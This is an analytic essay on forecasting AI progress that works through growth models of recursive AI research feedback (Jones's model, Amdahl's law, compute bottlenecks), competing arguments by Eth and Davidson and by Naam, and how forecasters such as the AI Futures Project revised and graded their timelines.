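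Finally, a forecaster should run the calculation with the lowest and highest defensible values as well as the central one. For Anthropic's pace of progress in October 2026, the lowest and highest are about 1.1 and 2.9. If both give nearly the same date, measuring the present speed-up more precisely would add little. If the dates are years apart, the forecast should include the range.

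## Working out whether the feedback sustains itself

AI progress keeps accelerating by itself only if each improvement speeds up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. A company whose AI has doubled the pace of research has therefore not necessarily started an intelligence explosion. If its next model speeds up research no further, progress continues at the doubled pace, or slows again as discoveries get harder.

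People often argue about whether "recursive self-improvement" has begun. METR (2026) found that some writers use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, some for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only for AI research done without people. METR therefore stopped using it as a technical term and instead tries to measure how strong the feedback is.

### Jones's growth model with AI added

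Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, the rate of discovery depends on how many researchers there are and on how much they have already discovered. For AI research,

yearly improvement in A ∝ L^λ × A^a

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour. The exponents λ and a are elasticities, the percentages by which the yearly improvement rises when L or A, respectively, rises by one percent. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, λ is below 1. If old discoveries help people make new ones, a is high. If researchers have already found most of the easy improvements, a is low or even negative.

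Without help from AI, a fixed number of researchers can keep progress accelerating only if a is above 1. If a is 0.5 and algorithms become four times as efficient, the researchers add twice as much efficiency each year as before, but to a total four times as large, so the growth rate halves. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a has been well below 1, and keeping the growth rate steady has required more and more research effort.

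AI adds a loop to this. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. The total elasticity E, which also appears in the model of narrow and broad ability, is the sum of a and the strength of this loop. If the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay constant,

progress fades if E < 1

progress is steady if E = 1

progress accelerates if E > 1

E is hard to measure directly, so Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into steps and derive an equivalent condition:

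r × u × c > 1

The return to research, r, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each extra percent of research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The value u is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and c is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. As long as a is below 1, E equals a + (1 − a) × r × u × c. E is therefore above 1 exactly when r × u × c is above 1, although the two values usually differ.

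### The September calibration

When progress is steady, r is the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year. Staff and experimental compute have also grown about threefold a year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

They estimate c from the ECI. Models trained with ten times the compute score about 15 points higher, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. If better algorithms raise capability just as extra compute does, c is 6.5.

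The product then exceeds 1 if u is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point on the index has to add more than about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole about 15 percent more productive.

The evidence on u is the weakest. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues treat that as the gain over those 16 points, or about 9 percent per point, compounded. The product is 0.56, so the condition fails.

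Even 9 percent is probably too high as an average, because staff tend to overestimate their uplift and because labour is only part of research effort. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that research effort grows with the square root of each, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the product falls to 0.28.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 4 in April and at about 12 in October. If the index rose seven or eight points in those six months, which would match its recent pace, each point added about 15 percent to their uplift. That rate would be at the threshold if research effort rose as much as uplift did, and about half the threshold under the square-root rule. These polls are too informal to settle anything, but they fit Cunningham and colleagues' expectation that u is rising, so they don't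 rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### A different estimate of algorithmic progress reverses the answer

The calibration uses threefold yearly algorithmic progress, but estimates go as high as Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite the tenfold figure but don't run the calculation with it. Substituting it raises r to ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The model then implies that progress sustains its own acceleration if each point on the index adds at least about 7 percent to research effort. With the uplift unchanged at 9 percent, the product becomes 1.2, which meets that condition.

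| Assumptions | Product r × u × c |
|---|---|
| September calibration | 0.56 |
| Research effort has doubled over the 16 points, not quadrupled | 0.28 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Tenfold, and research effort has only doubled | 0.59 |
| Tenfold, and research inputs grow fivefold a year | 0.81 |
| Tenfold, and c is 3.8 | 0.70 |

The last two rows matter because a forecaster can't always change one input without changing others. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. With c at 6.5, that takes a tenfold rise in effective compute each year. If algorithmic progress was also tenfold, training compute can't have grown. That is plausible for many of Anthropic's 2026 models, which used less compute than outsiders expected. But if training compute also grew fivefold, effective compute grew fiftyfold, and c has to be about 3.8 to match the 15 points, which puts the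 product below 1 again.

Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are growing faster, a given amount of algorithmic progress took more effort, so r is lower.

Threefold progress may therefore be too low an assumption, but assuming tenfold progress doesn't settle whether the feedback sustains itself either. A forecaster who reports only that the feedback is "not yet strong enough" omits how easily that answer changes.

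### From an elasticity to a date

The product shows whether progress accelerates, but the date depends on E. If E stays constant above 1, algorithmic efficiency reaches infinity after

1 / ((E − 1) × starting growth rate)

years, with the growth rate in logarithms. For progress that starts at threefold a year, the starting rate is ln 3, or 1.10.

| Total elasticity E | Time to unlimited growth |
|---|---|
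| 1.5 | 1.8 years |
| 1.2 | 4.6 years |
| 1.1 | 9.1 years |
| 1.0 | Never; progress stays at threefold a year |
| 0.9 | Never; progress slows to 1.7-fold a year after ten years |

Small differences in E thus greatly change the date, but they take a long time to show up in data. After one year, algorithms would be 3.2 times as efficient if E is 1.1 and 2.8 times as efficient if E is 0.9. The first case leads to an explosion and the second fades, but nobody could tell them apart within a year because estimates of past progress range from threefold to tenfold a year.

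Even with a product of 1.2, an explosion could still be years away. With tenfold algorithmic progress and no duplicated work between researchers (λ = 1), E is about 1.09, and growth becomes unlimited after five years. If λ is 0.5, this takes ten years. An explosion in 2027 would need much stronger feedback, for instance because u keeps rising as AI takes over more of the work.

These formulas also treat improvement as continuous, whereas companies have to train a new model before it can help with research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become unlimited unless the time needed to complete the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. With an E of 1.5, the first doubling of efficiency takes 6.4 months, and each later doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. The fourth takes 2.3 months, less than the roughly three months needed to train a leading model.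 From then on, the formula overstates the speed of progress unless training gets faster too.

### Why partial automation runs into a limit

So far u has been a single number, but there is a good reason for it to fall. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI can do and s is how much faster it does that share. If AI does 90 percent of research ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI then becomes ten times as fast again at the same tasks, the overall speedup rises only to 9.2. The speedup can't exceed 10, because people still take as long as before to do the remaining tenth. Automating 99 percent raises the limit to 100.

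A company can therefore see large gains from each new model for a while and then almost none, even though the models keep improving. u stays high only if AI keeps taking over more kinds of tasks, as well as getting faster at those it already does.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds a model around this difference. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks, and the number of AI researchers it can run doesn't grow. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

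The limit in Tadepalli's model is also less strict than in Amdahl's law, which assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. In the model, researchers can partly make up for too little of one task by doing more of another. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well this works, automating 90 percent of the tasks limits the gain to about 370-fold, compared with tenfold under Amdahl's law. The share of tasks that AI can do therefore does not by itself determine how much research speeds up.

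To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of human completion times across 96 of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Algorithms have made AI about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli turns these figures into two returns, both of which have to exceed 1:

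| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49 percent is a share of 200,000 simulations with different inputs, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that the efficiency return is lower than the capability return in 80 percent of the simulations. This result holds up fairly well against the worry that METR's tasks are too easy to check. If AI is improving only half as fast at the rest of research, the capability return falls to about 1.7, which is still above 1 and above the efficiency return.

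The efficiency return is calculated in nearly the same way as Cunningham and colleagues' r, and both are close to 1. Their agreement is weak support for either, because both divide uncertain estimates of algorithmic progress by the growth of research inputs. Tadepalli's model also makes two simplifications that could matter a lot. It leaves out experimental compute, and it counts an AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as a more efficient worker.

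### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce experiments

An AI company could soon have far more AI systems doing research than human staff, but they would all have to share its chips to test ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. If it is 0, research needs labour and experimental compute in fixed proportions. If it is below 1, a shortage of one eventually limits research however much there is of the other. If it is above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

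*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. On this estimate, labour can readily replace compute.

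But researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models, and those models kept growing, so cheaper compute didn't make such experiments cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, a million extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments. Progress could then sustain its own acceleration only if a were above 1, in which case human researchers could have started an explosion without AI.

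The two estimates use the same 27 observations, so the data can't show which is right. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to experiments and other unreleased training, which suggests a very different ratio, though the categories may not match exactly.

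A small test inside a company might not settle the question. Suppose labour and experimental compute are equally important today, and the company increases only labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with twice the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 2× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 10× |
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 35× |

Doubling the staff would show whether the elasticity is close to zero, but it would barely distinguish the other three cases, which differ enormously once AI provides 100 times the labour. Past data barely distinguish them either, because no company has had so many researchers per chip. The square-root rule behind Cotra's tenfold uplift corresponds to an elasticity of 1, so it is more reliable for moderate changes than for a sudden, very large increase in AI researchers.

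AI agents doing research may also get in each other's way. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from March 2026, predicts that adding compute and agents will bring more repetition and waste, so that progress looks closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that many agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. In Jones's model this means a low λ, which weakens the feedback but doesn't by itself rule out acceleration.

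### An acceleration that stops

E can also fall during an acceleration, as it would in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues consider likely. Even a temporary spurt can change a forecast a lot. Suppose the efficiency of algorithms starts out growing threefold a year, and E is 1.5 until they are ten times as efficient, then drops to 0.9. The tenfold gain takes 15 months, instead of 25 at a steady pace. By then, efficiency is growing about 32-fold a year. Growth slows from there, but the next tenfold gain takes only nine months.

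So even if E will fall below 1, dates based on a steady trend could still be wrong. Reaching an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher takes a limited amount of progress, and a spurt might be enough. An E above 1 today is also only weak evidence about growth in two years. Forecasters should try to estimate how much improvement is possible before the feedback weakens, which nobody has done well.

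### Eth and Davidson's case for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could well be strong enough to sustain itself once AI does all of the research. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers AI is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress slows.

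Suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The first doubling again takes two months, but two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and each doubling after that takes three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the number of AI researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

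The dividing line is again a return to research of 1. Eth and Davidson take estimates from several fields:

| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

Eth and Davidson trust the figure for image recognition more than most of the others, which are less relevant to leading AI systems. The estimate of 4 is especially rough because it comes from comparing a 28 percent yearly improvement in algorithms with growth of about 7 percent in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The figures for these fields mostly measure efficiency, so Eth and Davidson also allow for new abilities and for gains from the way people use a trained model. Their best guess is a return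 of 1 to 4.

But researchers achieved all this progress while their compute was growing. To account for this, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of hardware, which now includes both fading and explosive growth. They call an explosion "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way.

Several things could ease the shortage of experiments. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, AI researchers could design experiments more carefully and stop bad ones early, and small experiments sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. These measures would help more with experiments of a fixed size than with experiments that have to keep up with the newest models. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms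 don't increase the number of full-size experiments at all. AI would then have to become steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Many ideas have worked only at small scale, which suggests this is hard.

Training time is easier to deal with. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can use a factor of 3 to shorten training and the remaining factor of 10 to improve the next model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

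Progress could also be very fast without an explosion. If the return is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Naam's case against it

Naam (2026) calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden explosion. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that AI's contribution has sharply diminishing returns even where the figures for it are impressive. He also argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so AI companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

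The point about resources is true, but it isn't enough to settle whether the feedback sustains itself. In Jones's model, steady progress always requires exponentially growing effort when a is below 1. The answer depends on r, which compares how fast effort has to grow with how fast progress grows as a result. Eth and Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find and still get an r above 1.

Naam thinks the feedback is much weaker than Cunningham and colleagues do, although he uses their model to illustrate it. A product of 0.56 would need to be only 1.8 times as large for the feedback to sustain itself. If the feedback is five to ten times too weak, as Naam says, the product is between 0.1 and 0.2. If r stays at 1 and c at 6.5, each index point then adds only about 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, AI would have increased research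 effort by 28 to 64 percent instead of fourfold.

That is a reasonable estimate of what AI had done by early 2026. METR's survey of technical workers found that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and labour is only one input to research.

Another method described by Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar figure. They estimate that one index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If a company divides its money well between people, experiments and AI researchers, u equals that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute. Using 12 percent as the spending share gives a u of 0.02 to 0.04 and a product of 0.12 to 0.23, so the feedback is four to nine times too weak to sustain itself. Including salaries in total spending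 would lower the share and weaken the feedback further.

But this method assumes that the company has already settled on the best mix of spending. OpenAI's share for coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, so it has probably not settled. The estimate of 15 to 30 percent also comes from a 2023 study. The method is therefore more useful for describing the past than for forecasting the next year.

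METR has tested diminishing returns more directly by having AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem suggested that human labour cost about $2,500 for each one percent of speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This supports Naam's view that spending more on AI agents to do research stops helping quite soon, at least for models available in July 2026 and a problem people had already worked on heavily.

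Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed weakens this part of his case. It doesn't refute him, because a single large gain in research effort can speed up progress without any lasting feedback.

### The inputs on which the two sides differ

Naam disagrees with Eth and Davidson largely because they apply the condition to different moments. Naam measures today's feedback, in which AI does part of the research, while Eth and Davidson consider what happens once AI does all of it. At that point, a one percent gain in efficiency lets the company run one percent more AI researchers on the same chips, so if labour is all that matters, u × c is at least 1. In the September calibration, u × c is 0.56, and on Naam's figures it is 0.1 to 0.2 if r is 1. Naam could be right about 2026, and Eth and Davidson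 could be right about the year in which AI takes over the last research tasks.

Naam's result is therefore better evidence about when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive than about whether the feedback will stay weak, because weak feedback today means that AI does little to bring that date forward. Progress after that date depends on the return to research with fixed hardware, which Eth and Davidson put at anything from 0.5 to 2, and on how far AI labour can replace experiments. If it can't replace them at all, even full automation changes little, because extra AI researchers add nothing without more experiments.

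### Data that would narrow the range

Better measurements of algorithmic progress would probably help most. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Companies could measure this rate by running old and new methods on the same tasks and comparing how much compute they need. They should do this for both training and running models, because Cunningham and colleagues' r depends on progress in training, while Tadepalli's efficiency return depends on progress in running models. Repeating the test at several scales would also show how much of the gain depends on growing compute.

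To estimate u, a company could randomly give some teams its newest model and others the previous one. Most uplift studies compare AI with no AI, but the feedback depends on what the next improvement adds. If the two models are five index points apart, teams with the newer one would need to produce about twice as much research to meet the threshold of 15 percent per point. At 9 percent per point, they would produce about one and a half times as much. A well-run trial could detect that difference if the company measures research results rather than lines of code.

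Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI. They suggest testing whether labour can replace experiments by randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour could reduce the cost. A company could also ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. It should ask the same about a hundredfold increase, where the possible answers differ most, although the managers would be guessing about something no company has tried.

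AI labour allows a more informative trial. A company could give one team 100 times the usual number of AI agents but no extra experimental compute, then compare its results with an ordinary team's after a few months. If the larger team got ten times as much done, a shortage of experiments would be a much weaker objection to an explosion. If it got only twice as much done, the company would have strong evidence that AI labour alone can't keep progress accelerating, at least with the models and methods it had then.

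## Putting dates on the forecast and checking the record

No company has published the results of such a trial, so forecasters have to use a wide range for the strength of the feedback, as well as for present uplift, the doubling time and the growth of compute. Modellers usually run thousands of simulations, because choosing one central value for each input would give a single date and hide the uncertainty. Each simulation draws a value for every input from its range and calculates the date. If the event happens by 2030 in 60 percent of the runs, the model's probability that it happens by 2030 is 60 percent.

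### Errors that move together

Kokotajlo's hand calculation for an Automated Coder is small enough to show how this works. Suppose that coding uplift in August 2026 was equally likely to be 1.2, 2 or 4, and that the part above 1 is equally likely to double every 3.5, 5 or 8 months. With the threshold at an uplift of 20, the Automated Coder arrives after this many months:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
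|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 53 |

If the two inputs are independent, all nine results are equally likely. The median wait is 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The chance of waiting less than a year is one in nine, as is the chance of waiting more than four years.

The inputs probably aren't independent, though. Someone who finds that AI is already more useful than they thought has reason to expect that it is also improving faster. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* changes both estimates together for this reason. In the extreme case, high uplift always comes with fast doubling and low uplift with slow doubling, which leaves only waits of 9, 21 and 53 months. The median is still 21 months, but the chances of waiting less than a year and more than four years have each tripled to one in three. A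 forecast that treats linked errors as independent can therefore be far too confident even if its median is right.

Other errors offset each other. A forecaster who overestimates how fast compute grew will underestimate how much algorithmic progress contributed to a given past rise in capability. Sampling the two independently produces simulation runs that contradict the past data, and a careful modeller removes those runs.

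### Allowing for a wrong model, and for "never"

Simulations cover only the uncertainty about a model's inputs, and the model itself may be wrong. The simplest correction is to mix two forecasts:

P(by a date) = w × P(by that date if the model is right) + (1 − w) × P(by that date if it is wrong)

Here w is the forecaster's confidence in the model. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought its model's forecast was overconfident. The model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Lifland and colleagues report that he cut these to 60 and 80 percent. The formula gives the same figures if w is 0.8 and the chances if the model is wrong are 20 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2035. Using the formula makes forecasters decide what they expect if their model is wrong. Halstead's correction moved the date later, but by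 November the model's forecast of progress looked too slow.

The forecaster also has to decide how much probability to give to "never". The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026, it asked whether most of its panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined roughly as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80 percent chance, with 2050 as the middle date if it happens. Quoting 2050 alone leaves out the other 20 percent. With that 20 percent included, the chance by 2050 is only about 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent around 2057.

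The AI Futures Project's own August forecasts for an Automated Coder, on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down, show how much the later part of a distribution depends on judgement:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

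The three forecasters worked with the same model and the same evidence. Their 10 percent dates are five months apart, their medians are just over two years apart, and their 90 percent dates are 40 years apart. A delay of decades requires an obstacle that isn't visible in the trends, and they disagree about how likely such an obstacle is.

### The median, the most likely year and the scenario

Distributions like these rise steeply and then have a long tail, so the most likely year comes before the median. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 gives an event these chances: 8 percent by the end of 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029, 8 percent in 2030, 28 percent later and 10 percent never. The most likely year is 2027, even though the forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that the event won't happen that year. The median is in 2029. There is no average date, because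 the event may never happen.

This explains much of the confusion about *AI 2027*. In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved to 2028 while they were writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning that about one future in five would go at least that fast.

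A scenario also contains many details besides its date. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group wanted to play events all the way through because few people had done so. Such a story is useful for finding gaps in an argument, but a sequence of twenty steps, each with a 90 percent chance, has only a 12 percent chance of happening in full.

Newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. Lifland (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objects that several of them compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median or with the model's result when every input is set to its median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, by which the group means a TED-AI, moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 overstates the delay by a year.

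### How one group's dates moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later. Lifland did so partly because the group had corrected errors in its timelines model and partly because METR found that AI had slowed developers down. In April 2026 both moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues' reasons included new METR measurements, a shorter estimated doubling time for the horizon, and the sudden popularity of coding agents. In November Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A Superhuman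 AI Researcher must also be an Automated Coder, so Lifland's date for an Automated Coder had moved more than two years earlier in three months.

The group also graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), comparing each measurable prediction with what had happened. It found in February that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario's rapid acceleration starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent speed, those 21 months become 32, so the acceleration would start in December 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. After the group adjusted for slower growth in compute and staff, the period from the start of the acceleration to superintelligence became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

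The 65 percent figure averages results that differed widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5 percent in mid-2025 against a prediction of 85 percent. METR's 80 percent horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by one curve from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve the group had published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 percent. By July, with more data, the original method also gave a preliminary figure of about 75 percent, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

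For the November revision, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up research progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later. So the group found the world behind its scenario in August but ahead of it in November. The two results are compatible because the August grade covers benchmarks, revenue, compute and many other measures, while the November one covers only AI's effect on the pace of research. But in August that effect was much further behind schedule than most of the other measures. Either the effect grew extraordinarily fast during 2026 or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

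### Sound updating or a fragile method

Changing a forecast isn't a mistake in itself, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved within ranges they had already called plausible. Their model did worse on a much easier task, forecasting three months ahead. In August, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, it gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

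How much a forecaster should revise after such a surprise depends on the alternatives to the model. Suppose someone in August had 80 percent confidence in the model and 20 percent in a faster alternative, under which a 1.7-fold speedup by November had a 30 percent chance. If the speedup happens, they should make a large revision, raising their confidence in the alternative from 20 to 65 percent.

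But the news in November was an estimate based on METR's report, and METR's range was wide. If METR had a 15 percent chance of reporting such a figure even if the model were right, the probability of the alternative rises only to 33 percent. How much to revise the forecast in November therefore depends on how much one trusts the report, whose main evidence is mostly redacted.

The new dates also depend on each other. Lifland and colleagues used half a dozen methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They got the earliest date by taking their existing model and keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate. That is reasonable if the model's inputs were wrong but not if its structure was, and the group could not establish which was wrong. Several other methods start from METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures on automation or Anthropic staff's self-reports. If Anthropic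 is unusual, or if its staff overestimate their uplift more than they used to, many of the dates will be too early.

Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks many people were making updates they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. One test for slow updating is whether a forecaster's revisions keep going the same way. They shouldn't, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. (Strictly, this applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but it usually holds for median dates too.) Between February 2025 and November 2026, Kokotajlo moved his dates later four times and then earlier three times. If each direction were a coin toss, seven moves would contain at most one reversal about 11 percent of the time, so his record is weak evidence that he reacts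 to news too slowly.

So the direction of the November revision seems right, but its size seems fragile. A forecaster can test this by removing the most important source and recalculating the date. Without METR's report, Kokotajlo's last forecast gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz, who gives slightly less than even odds for 2027, falls between the two. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028.

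### Predictions that came too early and too late

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sixty-one years later, they still can't. That same year, Good published his paper on the ultraintelligent machine, which he thought would probably exist before 2000. Both men knew the field well, but their dates were still decades too early.

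Recent forecasts have more often underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with events up to 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts gave 24.6 percent.

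The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated by more than thirtyfold how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air.

LEAP has recorded similar misses on AI:

- In autumn 2025, experts gave a 10 percent chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). AI had helped to settle two of them by November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which fills 17 million lines of Lean. Some of the low forecasts came from the wording, because respondents noted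 that the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication.

- In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, so 33 percent meant solving five.

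- In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week at 50 percent success would be about eight hours at 80 percent if the old ratio of roughly five still holds, so AI may have got there already.

People who follow AI closely made better forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 such people. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

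| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

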